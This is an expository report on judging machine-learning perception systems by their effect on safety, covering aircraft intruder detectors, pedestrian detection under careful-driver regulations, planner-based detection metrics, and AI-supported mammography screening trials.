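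Part of the reason is that the controller sometimes does nothing even when the detector finds the intruder. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the logic of ACAS X, the designated successor to the warning system that airliners carry today. The controller in the experiment is loosely modeled on ACAS X. In their simplified example, ACAS X issues no advice when neither climbing nor descending could prevent the collision. It also waits when a distant intruder is at nearly the same height, until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. In either situation, a momentary miss by the detector would not change what the controller does.

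### A thousand encounters

The detector gives a confidence p̂ that an intruder is present, and the training loss interpolates between the two prices:

price = p̂ ρ(s, 0) + (1 − p̂) ρ(s, 1),

where an error of 1 means a miss. If a miss costs 100 more than a detection, raising the confidence by 0.1 lowers the price by 10. If it costs only 1 more, the gain is 0.1. Training therefore raises confidence mainly where a detection would help.

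Corso and colleagues trained detectors in four ways, three times each, and tested them in 1,000 simulated encounters. The aircraft approached each other almost head-on at 45 to 55 m/s, and every encounter would have ended in a near-collision if neither had manoeuvred. They counted a near-collision when the aircraft were less than 50 m apart vertically and less than 100 m apart horizontally at the same time. The usual aviation limits are 100 feet (about 30 m) vertically and 500 feet (about 150 m) horizontally. They also measured precision and recall on 1,000 separate images with intruders spread evenly across the field of view.

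| Training method | Near-collisions compared with ordinary training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk-sensitive loss | Slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-based choice of data | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Near-collisions fell by a third, but recall rose by one percentage point, which is within its margin of error. An engineer comparing the detectors on recall alone would have had no reason to prefer the safer ones.

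Nearly all of the benefit came from the choice of data. The loss may have helped less here than for the pendulum because an angle estimate can be wrong in a safe direction, whereas there is no safe way to miss an aircraft. With three trials per method, the difference between 33% and 37% is also too small to support much of a conclusion.

Ordinary detection scores are still a rough guide to safety. Smyers, Katz and colleagues' *AVOIDDS* (2023), a benchmark from the same laboratory, simulated 8,640 encounters in varied weather, light and terrain. Conditions with better detection scores generally had fewer near-collisions. But the Boeing 737, the easiest of the three types of intruder to detect, ranked only second for safety.

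### A new controller, a new metric

A heavier aircraft with the same camera and detector, but able to climb at only 4 m/s, would need 12.5 seconds to gain 50 m. A one-second miss with 7 seconds left, which was decisive before, would make no difference because it would already be too late to climb clear. A miss with 13 seconds left, which was harmless before, would now cause a near-collision. If the aircraft close at 100 m/s, the critical distance moves from about 700 m to about 1,300 m, where the intruder looks much smaller. The same detector therefore has a different risk score on the heavier aircraft, and the training images that the first aircraft needed show intruders at the wrong distance for the second.

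Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimate, Don't Imitate*, give a formula for this dependence in robots whose controllers respond smoothly. If e is a small error in the estimated state and J lists how strongly the controller's action responds to each part of that state, then the action changes by about Je, and the squared size of the change is

eᵀ M e, with M = JᵀJ.

M sets how much each part of the error counts, and it comes entirely from the controller. Suppose one controller's push is the speed plus three times the tilt, and another's is the tilt plus three times the speed. An error of 0.1 in the tilt then changes the first push by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, so its squared effect is nine times as large with the first controller. A robot arm that had to roll balls to set positions on a tray succeeded in 64% of attempts when the researchers trained its vision component on a mixture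 of ordinary error and this kind of action error, up from 29% with ordinary error alone.

This metric covers only the next action, not its consequences, which matters if the system can recover. Pham Cong and Ho (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how sharper images changed single decisions by automated driving systems. In 70 simulated cases where the change affected safety over the next eight seconds, the single-step score predicted the direction of the effect 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. They also found that the same improvement in detection can help one system and harm another, as it did for 40 of the 79 images where it changed the results of both systems.

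A manufacturer that changes the controller therefore has to recalculate the risk of each error. Corso and colleagues did this calculation in less than ten seconds, but training a detector took about 11 hours, and the new weights may require new images. A buyer can compare two suppliers' risk scores only if they refer to the same controller. If no controller exists yet, an engineer could use a cruder substitute, such as the effort needed to avoid the collision that an error might cause. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes this for cars.

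### Guesses, memory and false alarms

The error model can affect the estimated harm of each detection error as much as the controller does. Suppose the detector misses an intruder, and only two more pictures will arrive before it is too late to climb. If the model uses a 90% chance of detection in each picture, independent of the others, the calculated chance of missing the intruder in both is 1%. If the true detection rate is 40%, the chance is 36%, and the first miss was far more dangerous than the calculation suggested. The researchers sensibly based their error model on the ordinary detector's results on 10,000 images, but the model starts to become outdated once they train a better detector. Repeating the calculation after each round of training would help.

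The method also assumes that each report depends only on the current state, but many working systems combine reports over time. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) flew a drone that avoids other drones using cameras alone. It tracks each intruder with Kalman filters, which predict the intruder's next position and correct the prediction with every new detection. With such a filter, one miss in the middle of a track may hardly matter, while a late first detection or a long run of misses could be disastrous. How dangerous a miss is then depends on the earlier detections, and Corso and colleagues acknowledge that their risk function does not account for this.

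Their decision to leave false alarms out of the measure is harder to accept. They argue that false alarms make the system less efficient but do not affect the risk of collision, which is reasonable for a simulated aircraft that always obeys its controller. But Katz and colleagues warn in their review that unnecessary alerts can lead to fatigue and distrust in pilots. A pilot who hesitates for five seconds before climbing at 8 m/s loses 40 m of the 50 m of height that the manoeuvre had to provide. False detections can also disrupt automatic systems, as they often did with the ViSafe drone's safety controller until Kapoor and colleagues filtered them.

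The precision figures in the table are only partly reassuring, because every test image contained an intruder, while a real camera is pointed at empty sky most of the time. A better cost function would penalize false alarms directly. ACAS X already does something similar by assigning a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

### From a limit on collisions to a limit on misses

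A price shows which errors to reduce first but not when the detector is good enough. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, start from the system-level requirement instead. They set a limit on near-collisions, 30% of a set of dangerous encounters, and look for every detector that would meet it. They describe a detector by its field of view and by a line along which its chance of finding an intruder falls with distance r:

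P(r) = y₀ (1 − r/x₀), for distances between 200 and 1,000 m.

With y₀ = 1 and x₀ = 2,000 m, for example, the detector finds an intruder in 75% of pictures at 500 m and 50% at 1,000 m. The direct approach is to simulate 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations of the three numbers, a total of about 35 million. The team's faster method estimates the result for each combination partly from the results for similar ones. For the pendulum, it found most of the acceptable combinations in 500 simulated runs, compared with 4.4 million for the direct approach. The result is a requirement for the detector alone, which a supplier can test without a flight simulator, but it is valid only for the controller and encounters in the simulation.

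Detection may also depend on more than distance. Kapoor and colleagues report a risk ratio, the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it. In simulation, the ratio was 0.1 for intruders above the horizon and 0.91 for those below it, where the detector must pick them out against the ground. In real flights, the drone kept a safe distance in all six encounters with intruders above the horizon but in only two of six with intruders below it. Pooling the simulated encounters gives a ratio of about 0.5, which describes neither case. A requirement could specify a separate detection curve for each background, but restricting the system to intruders above the horizon would not work, because an aircraft cannot control where others fly.

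## Braking for pedestrians as a careful driver would

The rules require a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, so it has to brake as such a driver would when someone steps into the road. They set no minimum for how many pedestrians its camera must find, so the engineers who train the pedestrian detector have to turn the standard for the whole car into a requirement for their component. The share of camera frames in which the detector finds the pedestrian is a bad measure for this purpose, even though it is the obvious choice.

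### The driver in the rules

UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), describes a careful driver in numbers. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves at up to 130 km/h. The system must avoid collisions that a person could have prevented, and an annex sets out two simulated drivers as guidance for deciding which collisions those are.

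| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a car cutting in when | It strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | Its predicted path makes a collision possible |
| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | No separate allowance |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | Full, at 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²), reached in 0.6 s | Proportional to the risk, up to 4 m/s² normally and 6 m/s² in an emergency |

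Both drivers deal only with other vehicles, which may cut in, pull away and reveal an obstacle, or brake suddenly. A separate rule for pedestrians says that a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must not hit a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h and is heading for the middle of its front end. At higher speeds, the car only has to reduce the potential for a collision.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard but gives no numbers. Ministers must write safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government consulted on a draft between June and September 2026. According to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft draws on behaviours typical of such drivers, including anticipating hazards and adapting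 to road conditions.

Wider UN rules are close to taking effect. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, with support from China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, among others (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Their central principle is again the competent and careful driver. Regulation 185, part of the package, was not yet in force in early December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected.

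The new rules leave much of the measuring to manufacturers. They depend more on safety management, a written safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A British proposal from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the human standard, with or without a simulated driver. A manufacturer that uses a simulated driver has to decide how good that driver should be.

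### Average, careful or ideal

An average is the easiest benchmark to calculate, because it needs only crash statistics, but it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose nine drivers in ten are attentive and have one crash per million kilometres, while the tenth is distracted and has eleven. If they all drive equally far, the average is two. A car with 1.9 crashes per million kilometres does better than the average but still crashes almost twice as often as an attentive driver. The UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) promises a higher standard than the average driver, which this car would meet even though it would not meet the standard in the Act.

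A careful driver is a better benchmark, but somebody has to specify the driver correctly. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both of Regulation 157's simulated drivers on 38 near-crashes recorded on American roads. In each one, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the person behind had braked in time. They reconstructed the events, removed the person's braking and let each simulated driver take over.

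The first simulated driver reacted in 34 of the events. It braked later than the real person in 27 of them and crashed in three. Across the 34, it braked a median of half a second later than the person. It waits for the other car to leave a fixed zone and then takes a fixed time to respond, however fast that car is moving sideways. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. The second driver never crashed. It braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 events, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

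Two-thirds of the people in the recordings were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was probably average or somewhat less safe than average. A driver that officials call "competent and careful" should have reacted sooner than these people, but the first driver reacted later. An automated car that only has to match it could be dangerous. The second driver brakes at the first slight drift of a neighbouring car, so it may avoid collisions that no careful person could avoid. The rule would then require better-than-human performance without anyone having decided that it should.

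Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a stricter benchmark, a simulated driver called NIEON that is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, which avoids the fixed delay that made the first UN driver crash. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo placed this driver in simulations of real fatal crashes. It prevented 62.5% of them and lowered the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's own software prevented 75% and lowered the risk by 93%. The company built both the benchmark and the software, so an outside replication would be useful, although the benchmark is a demanding one.

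No human driver stays as attentive as NIEON all day. That seems a reason to prefer it as the standard for emergencies, since a camera doesn't have human lapses of attention and there is little point in making allowances for them. But none of these simulated drivers covers everything that makes a driver careful, because they mostly describe what happens once a conflict has begun. A careful driver also slows down before any conflict begins, for example when passing a school at home time.

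### From a stopping distance to a deadline

To find out what the detector must do, an engineer can start from the distance the car needs to stop. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take hold and a steady deceleration a, that distance is

d = v t + v² / (2a).

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 6.9 m before it starts to slow and another 13.8 m before it stops, 20.7 m in all. If a pedestrian becomes visible 40 m ahead, the car can travel 19.3 m before it has to react. That takes about 1.4 s, during which a camera running at ten frames per second records about 14 frames. The detector has to find the pedestrian within those frames for the car to stop in time, though a later detection may still reduce the force of the impact.

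The deadline is very sensitive to speed:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time left to detect a pedestrian first visible at 40 m | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | 3.7 s | 37 |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 1.4 s | 14 |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | 0.7 s | 7 |
| 70 km/h | 36.7 m | 0.2 s | 2 |

A wet road can leave the detector no time to respond. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the braking distance in metres as s²/(250f), where s is the speed in km/h and f is the friction between tyre and road. They set f to 0.75 for dry asphalt and 0.25 for wet. On the wet road, a car at 50 km/h needs 40 m to brake, so even a perfect detector could not save a pedestrian who appears 40 m away. The car would have to slow to about 36 km/h to give the detector its 14 frames again. The controller must make that reduction,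 because a better detector cannot shorten the braking distance.

Vassilev and colleagues run several detectors on the same scene, average their confidence that a stop sign is present, and plot the average against the distance to the sign. They count the result as safe if the average is above a threshold before the car is within its stopping distance of the sign. In their experiments, poor light from fog or a low sun harmed detection most. They warn that their threshold suits only this manoeuvre.

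The same arithmetic works for a human benchmark. Suppose the first driver in Regulation 157 reacted to pedestrians with the timings that UNECE wrote for vehicles. From 50 km/h, that driver would travel 16 m before braking, 8 m while the brakes build up to full force and 9 m more before stopping, about 33 m in total. An automated car that needs only 20.7 m can travel the other 12 m before detecting the pedestrian and still stop within the same distance. Its detector therefore has about 0.86 s, or eight or nine frames, to find the pedestrian.

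If the pedestrian appears at 30 m instead, the simulated human hits them at about 23 km/h. The collision is unpreventable by human standards, but the automated car can avoid it if its detector responds within 0.67 s. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that people cannot, and the regulation still requires them to minimise risk in such cases. But a manufacturer that used the human benchmark as its only target would have no reason to build the faster detector. The benchmark also leaves out anticipation. If the same simulated human had already slowed to 30 km/h, they would need only about 17 m to stop and would do so well short of the pedestrian.

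### Missing the same person fourteen times

Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 20% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all 14 frames is

0.2¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in six billion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector either finds a given pedestrian in every frame or in none, the chance is 0.2. The detector's accuracy per frame is 80% in both cases.

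Real detectors are somewhere in between, but their misses are probably far from independent. The pedestrian wears the same coat in all 14 frames and stands in front of the same hedge, in the same light. A child too small for the detector to recognise in the first frame is only slightly larger in the second. In a simple model where the overall miss rate is 20% and q is the chance that a miss is followed by another, the chance of missing all 14 frames is 0.2 × q¹³.

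| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing all 14 frames |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 1 in 6 billion |
| 0.5 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 91 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 1 in 5 |

A test that reports only the share of frames with a correct detection cannot distinguish between these rows, and it can even rank two detectors in the wrong order. If a detector scores 95% because it never sees one pedestrian in twenty, the car will hit that pedestrian. A detector that misses 20% of frames at random scores only 80%, but a car using it will hit almost nobody.

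Braking errors also depend on how the controller responds to detections. If 1% of frames contained a false detection and each one triggered the brakes, the car would brake for nothing about every ten seconds. If it braked only after three detections in a row, and false detections were independent, this would happen about every 28 hours. But the rule also delays braking for real pedestrians. If the detector independently misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, the car has about a 1% chance of not braking within 14 frames, compared with one in six billion if it braked after a single detection.

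Per-frame accuracy is therefore the wrong metric for this task. A better one is the share of encounters in which the car confirms the pedestrian early enough for braking to work. This metric is calculated per pedestrian rather than per frame, and it accounts for the confirmation rule and the stopping distance.

Counting people also gives a more accurate idea of how much evidence a test provides. If the detector finds the pedestrian in time in all of 1,000 recorded encounters, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of encounters like these. If each encounter has 14 frames and the detector misses the pedestrian in none of them, someone who treated the 14,000 frames as separate trials would put the limit at about 0.02%, which is 14 times too low if misses within an encounter are fully correlated. Recording more frames of the same people would add little evidence.

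### Scores that take account of the drive

Researchers usually compare object detectors by average precision, which has the same weakness. The tester first decides whether each box that the detector draws is close enough to the true one, D being the detected box and G the true one:

overlap = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|.

Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Benchmarks set a minimum for this ratio, such as 0.5 or 0.7. The tester then gradually lowers the confidence needed for a detection and averages the precision over all levels of recall. In this average, a pedestrian 10 m ahead counts as much as one 80 m away behind a fence, and missing one person 14 times counts as much as missing 14 people once each.

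The overlap threshold can also be irrelevant to braking. If the box around a pedestrian 60 cm wide is the right size but 20 cm too far to one side, the overlap is 0.5. A benchmark that requires 0.7 would record a miss and a false alarm, although the car would brake just the same.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed asking whether an error changes what the car intends to do. They run a planner, the program that chooses the car's path, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives probabilities for where the car will be over the next few seconds. The score is the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

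PKL = Σ KL( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) ), summed over future moments.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are the same. Suppose the planner would brake with probability 0.9 if the detector found a pedestrian, but the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability falls to 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car behind a fence, and the probability of braking changes only from 0.10 to 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005. Average precision would count one miss in each case.

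However, the score measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm the change does. If the road is empty and a false detection raises the probability of braking from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is again 1.76, though few people would consider a needless stop as bad as running someone over. The risk functions that Corso and colleagues used for aircraft do account for how bad the outcome is. PKL also reflects the planner's faults. If a planner gives too little weight to children, its plan will barely change when the detector misses one, and the detector will still get a good score.

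Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, weight misses by harm without using a planner. They start from standard scores for detection and tracking and apply stricter standards to nearby objects. They then predict where the car and everything around it will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. If an undetected object would come too close in that time, they estimate the speed of the impact and multiply the score for that frame by a penalty:

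| Likely result of the collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Risk of minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Risk of serious injuries | 0.5 |
| High probability of death | 0 |

The braking time depends on the weather. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 2 s to stop, so the metric covers the next 2.2 s. If rain halves the braking force, it covers the next 4.4 s, which includes a pedestrian whose path will meet the car's in three seconds. This is a sensible way to include road conditions in a detector's score. The factors are judgements, and someone who thought a serious injury was more than twice as bad as a minor one would choose different ones. Volk and colleagues also include the time that detection takes, which matters because a penalty for each frame does not by itself distinguish scattered misses from consecutive ones. The effort-based metrics of 2026 are another attempt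 at the same problem, and rate an error by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve to avoid the resulting collision.

The newer scores matter only if average precision is a poor predictor of good driving. The evidence is limited and doesn't clearly favour them. When Philion and colleagues showed people scenes on which PKL and a standard metric disagreed, the people sided with PKL 79% of the time, but the study measured human opinion without testing the detectors in driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into a complete driving system in a simulator. The metric that predicted driving performance better than average precision was a conventional one, the nuScenes detection score, which gives half its weight to average precision and half to errors in detected objects' position, size, direction,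 speed and other attributes. They advised against relying on planner-based metrics alone.

This result makes sense because a car that detects a pedestrian but misjudges their speed may fail to predict that they are about to step into its path. Volk and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a self-driving car's software classified a pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and predicted a different path each time. The software would have scored well on a metric that measured only whether it had detected an object.

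Pham Cong and Ho found that a single-step score predicted the effect on safety only 57% of the time, which also suggests caution about metrics that evaluate one decision. Volk and colleagues compared their score with other metrics on real and virtual data, which shows how the scores differ but not which best predicts a crash. Settling that for safety-weighted scores would require comparing them with collisions in closed-loop driving. For now, it is probably sensible to discard poor detectors using a score that is quick to compute, then test the rest in a simulator with the real controller attached.

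### Writing the requirement down

The team that trains the detector still needs something in writing. AMLAS, a guide from the University of York, is one of the more careful attempts to explain how to produce it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a pedestrian crossing as an example and proceed in stages:

1. Safety engineers study the hazards of the whole car and give the component its share of the work. When the car is 50 m from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct positions. This wording does not assume any particular technology.
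2. Engineers translate "correct position" into something they can measure on an image. For example, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.
3. They write performance requirements. The component must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and identify the presence of anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
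4. They write robustness requirements. The component must do this in the full range of lighting the car will meet, whatever the person's pose.

The 50 m distance in the first step is reasonable on some roads but not others. At 50 km/h on dry asphalt, it leaves 2.1 s before the car has to brake. With Vassilev and colleagues' value for wet asphalt, it leaves about 0.2 s.

The 0.93 figure has the problem described above. If it means the share of pedestrians found in each frame, a detector could meet it by missing people in a random 7% of frames, which is harmless, or by missing 7% of people in every frame where they appear, which is dangerous. If it means the share of all frames classified correctly, it is an even weaker requirement, because a detector that never reports anyone scores 0.95 when only 5% of frames contain a person. These figures are only illustrations, and Hawkins and colleagues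 warn against relying on a single measure. They also note that mistakes of the same kind can differ in severity, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

AMLAS also includes a step that could catch the problem. Before testing the real detector, engineers check the requirement itself, either by expert review or by simulating a system that meets it. If they simulated a detector that misses 7% of pedestrians completely, the simulated car would hit people, and they would see that their requirement permitted it. But the check works only if somebody thinks of simulating that kind of detector, because one that misses a random 7% of frames would pass.

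A requirement for the crossing could instead be that the component confirms a pedestrian on or near it within 1.4 s in at least a stated share of encounters, when the pedestrian is visible from 40 m and the car is travelling at up to 50 km/h on a dry road. The component should meet that share separately for children and for each kind of light and weather. The share would have to be very high, because at 99.9% a fleet with ten million such encounters a year would still confirm 10,000 pedestrians too late, although many of them would never step in front of the car.

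In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) object to AMLAS separating performance from robustness. They would write one performance requirement with a list of the conditions under which it must hold, which is close to Freiesleben and Grote's idea of a domain. To build the list, they take 22 things that can go wrong with a car's camera, such as a scratched lens, a knock that moves the camera or interference from other electronics. They sort these into five groups, give each a few levels of severity and write out the possible combinations within each group.

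The groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, a manageable total of 252. But a car can have a scratched lens and an ageing sensor in low sun at the same time, and combining the groups freely gives about 81 million cases. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical cases to future work.

In their example, a scratch has "low" severity if the detector can tolerate it and "high" severity if it impairs detection. A requirement that the detector work with low-severity scratches would then be met by definition. Measuring scratches by something other than their effect on the detector, such as the share of the lens they cover, would avoid this.

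### Tracing a collision back to its cause

Requirements written in advance will miss things, so it makes sense to work in the other direction as well. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start with a simulated collision and look for the requirement or assumption behind it. They use a rule from conventional software engineering:

D, S ⊨ R.

The requirement R holds if the assumptions D about the world are true and the system behaves as its specification S describes. A collision with a pedestrian violates R, so either D was false or S was inadequate, unless R itself needs rewording. To find failures, a search program generates scenarios in a driving simulator, favouring those that end in collisions or late braking. The researchers discard failures outside the conditions the car was meant for and group the rest by cause.

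Their car had a small off-the-shelf detector and a simple braking rule. It stopped fairly reliably for adults but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to brake. This is correlated missing in a very plain form. The assumption that had failed was that a pedestrian who is present and in view is also large enough in the picture to recognise. The team then tried several remedies:

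| Change | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Hardly any improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

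The first row shows that average precision can mislead, since it improved by 17% without solving the problem. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's slower processing, but that added only 1.6 milliseconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 cm in that time. It seems more likely that the larger model was better on average but still not good enough on the pedestrians that mattered.

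The last row shows what a change outside the detector can achieve. When the detector reports a child with 30% confidence, the car has good reason to slow down, though not to make an emergency stop. One second of braking at 2 m/s² takes a car from 50 to about 43 km/h and shortens the distance it then needs to stop from 20.7 m to 16 m, which gives the detector more time to identify the object. Careful drivers do much the same when they see something they can't identify at the roadside. The drawback is that the car brakes unnecessarily more often, as it did when the team changed the model and its thresholds to miss fewer children.

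The experiments are small. In the original fog test, the car made five runs for each type of pedestrian. The team reports that in 50% fog the car never braked successfully before further training and always did afterward. But if the new test was the same size, five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The results are therefore better evidence of where the faults were than of how safe the repaired car is.

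## Reading mammograms in a screening programme

When a radiologist judges a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) to be normal, nobody can check the decision at the time. But if the woman already has cancer, it will usually be found later, through symptoms or at her next screening. Programmes record these diagnoses, so researchers can use them to assess both the radiologists and an AI, rather than treating the radiologists' decisions as the correct answers.

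### From four images to a biopsy

A routine mammogram consists of four images, two of each breast. In the United States one radiologist usually reads them, while programmes elsewhere mostly use two. If the two disagree, a panel or a further reader decides whether to recall the woman. A woman who is recalled has more scans and, if these look suspicious, a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination under a microscope.

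An AI system gives each mammogram a score, and the programme chooses the threshold above which the system flags it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for such a system. It can advise the radiologists, replace one of them, or sort the mammograms so that one radiologist reads some and two read others.

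Developers usually report sensitivity (the share of cancers that the AI flags), specificity (the share of healthy women it does not flag) and the area under the curve, or AUC (the chance that a woman with cancer gets a higher score than a woman without it). A programme's managers want to know how many cancers they will find, how many healthy women they will recall, how many hours the radiologists will work, and how many interval cancers (those diagnosed between two screenings) will appear. Small changes in the developers' measures can mean large changes in these numbers. If 80 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, a drop in specificity from 98% to 97% raises the number of false recalls from 198 to 298.

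A model that outperforms one radiologist may still do worse than the full screening system it joins. In the Danish data from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, while two readers with arbitration found 73.9% at almost the same specificity.

Radiologists also decide which flagged women to recall. In a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, radiologists in consensus discussions recalled women less often if only the AI had flagged them, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Yet recalls that began with the AI were 85% more likely to reveal a cancer than those that began with one radiologist, as Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports. The radiologists may have trusted the AI too little, but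 their strictness could also explain part of the difference, because a panel that accepts only the most convincing flags will find more cancer per recall.

### Marking the radiologists

How good the radiologists look depends on how long the researchers wait. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, scored the same Swedish readings against cancers diagnosed within four different periods:

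| Follow-up after the mammogram | Radiologists' measured sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

Most cancers diagnosed within a year are in women whom the radiologists recalled, so a short follow-up makes the radiologists look better than they are. A long follow-up includes tumours that nobody could have seen on the original images. The three AI systems in the study looked worse than the radiologists at 12 and 24 months and about equal at 36.

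Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months as the shortest period that does not favour the radiologists. Their main evidence is that the AI systems match the radiologists at that point, which is somewhat circular. A better reason to choose a period is that it runs to the end of the next screening round, when the programme can next find the cancer. Kelly and colleagues used 39 months because Britain screens women every three years.

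Researchers ran Google's AI on past mammograms from 115,973 women. It found 54.1% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, against 43.7% for the first reader, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The AI flagged about 84 of the 336 interval cancers and 198 of the 789 that the programme found only at the next screening. Scoring the AI by its agreement with the programme's original decisions would count all 282 as false alarms. The AI also missed about 76 of the 876 cancers that the programme had found at the time.

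Some of the 282 are less impressive than they seem, because the AI did not always mark the right spot. For the interval cancers, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the precise spot only 58% of the time. A woman recalled because of the wrong spot may go home with her cancer still undiagnosed.

An AI and a radiologist can have similar accuracy but detect different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* set an AI's threshold to match the specificity of Danish first readers, and the two had comparable accuracy on every measure. But the AI flagged fewer of the cancers that screening had detected (1,156, against 1,252 for the readers) and more interval cancers (117, against 39).

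Radiologists also don't perform at a fixed level that an AI could be required to match. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread 758 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% for the original readers in routine screening, but their specificity was 67% rather than 98%. Radiologists apparently see more cancer when they expect more of it. AI advice then raised specificity to 86% but lowered sensitivity to 75%, a net loss of 23 detected cancers. A manufacturer that took its human benchmark from such a test would be aiming for performance that doesn't occur in a real clinic.

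### The Swedish trial

The most direct way to evaluate the whole system is to compare what happens to women screened with and without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI scored each mammogram, and one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores while two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

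The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Before looking at the results, the researchers decided to accept the new system only if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than the old system's. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, this non-inferiority margin is the tolerance. At the control group's rate, it allows up to about 3.5 additional interval cancers per 10,000 women.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
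|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

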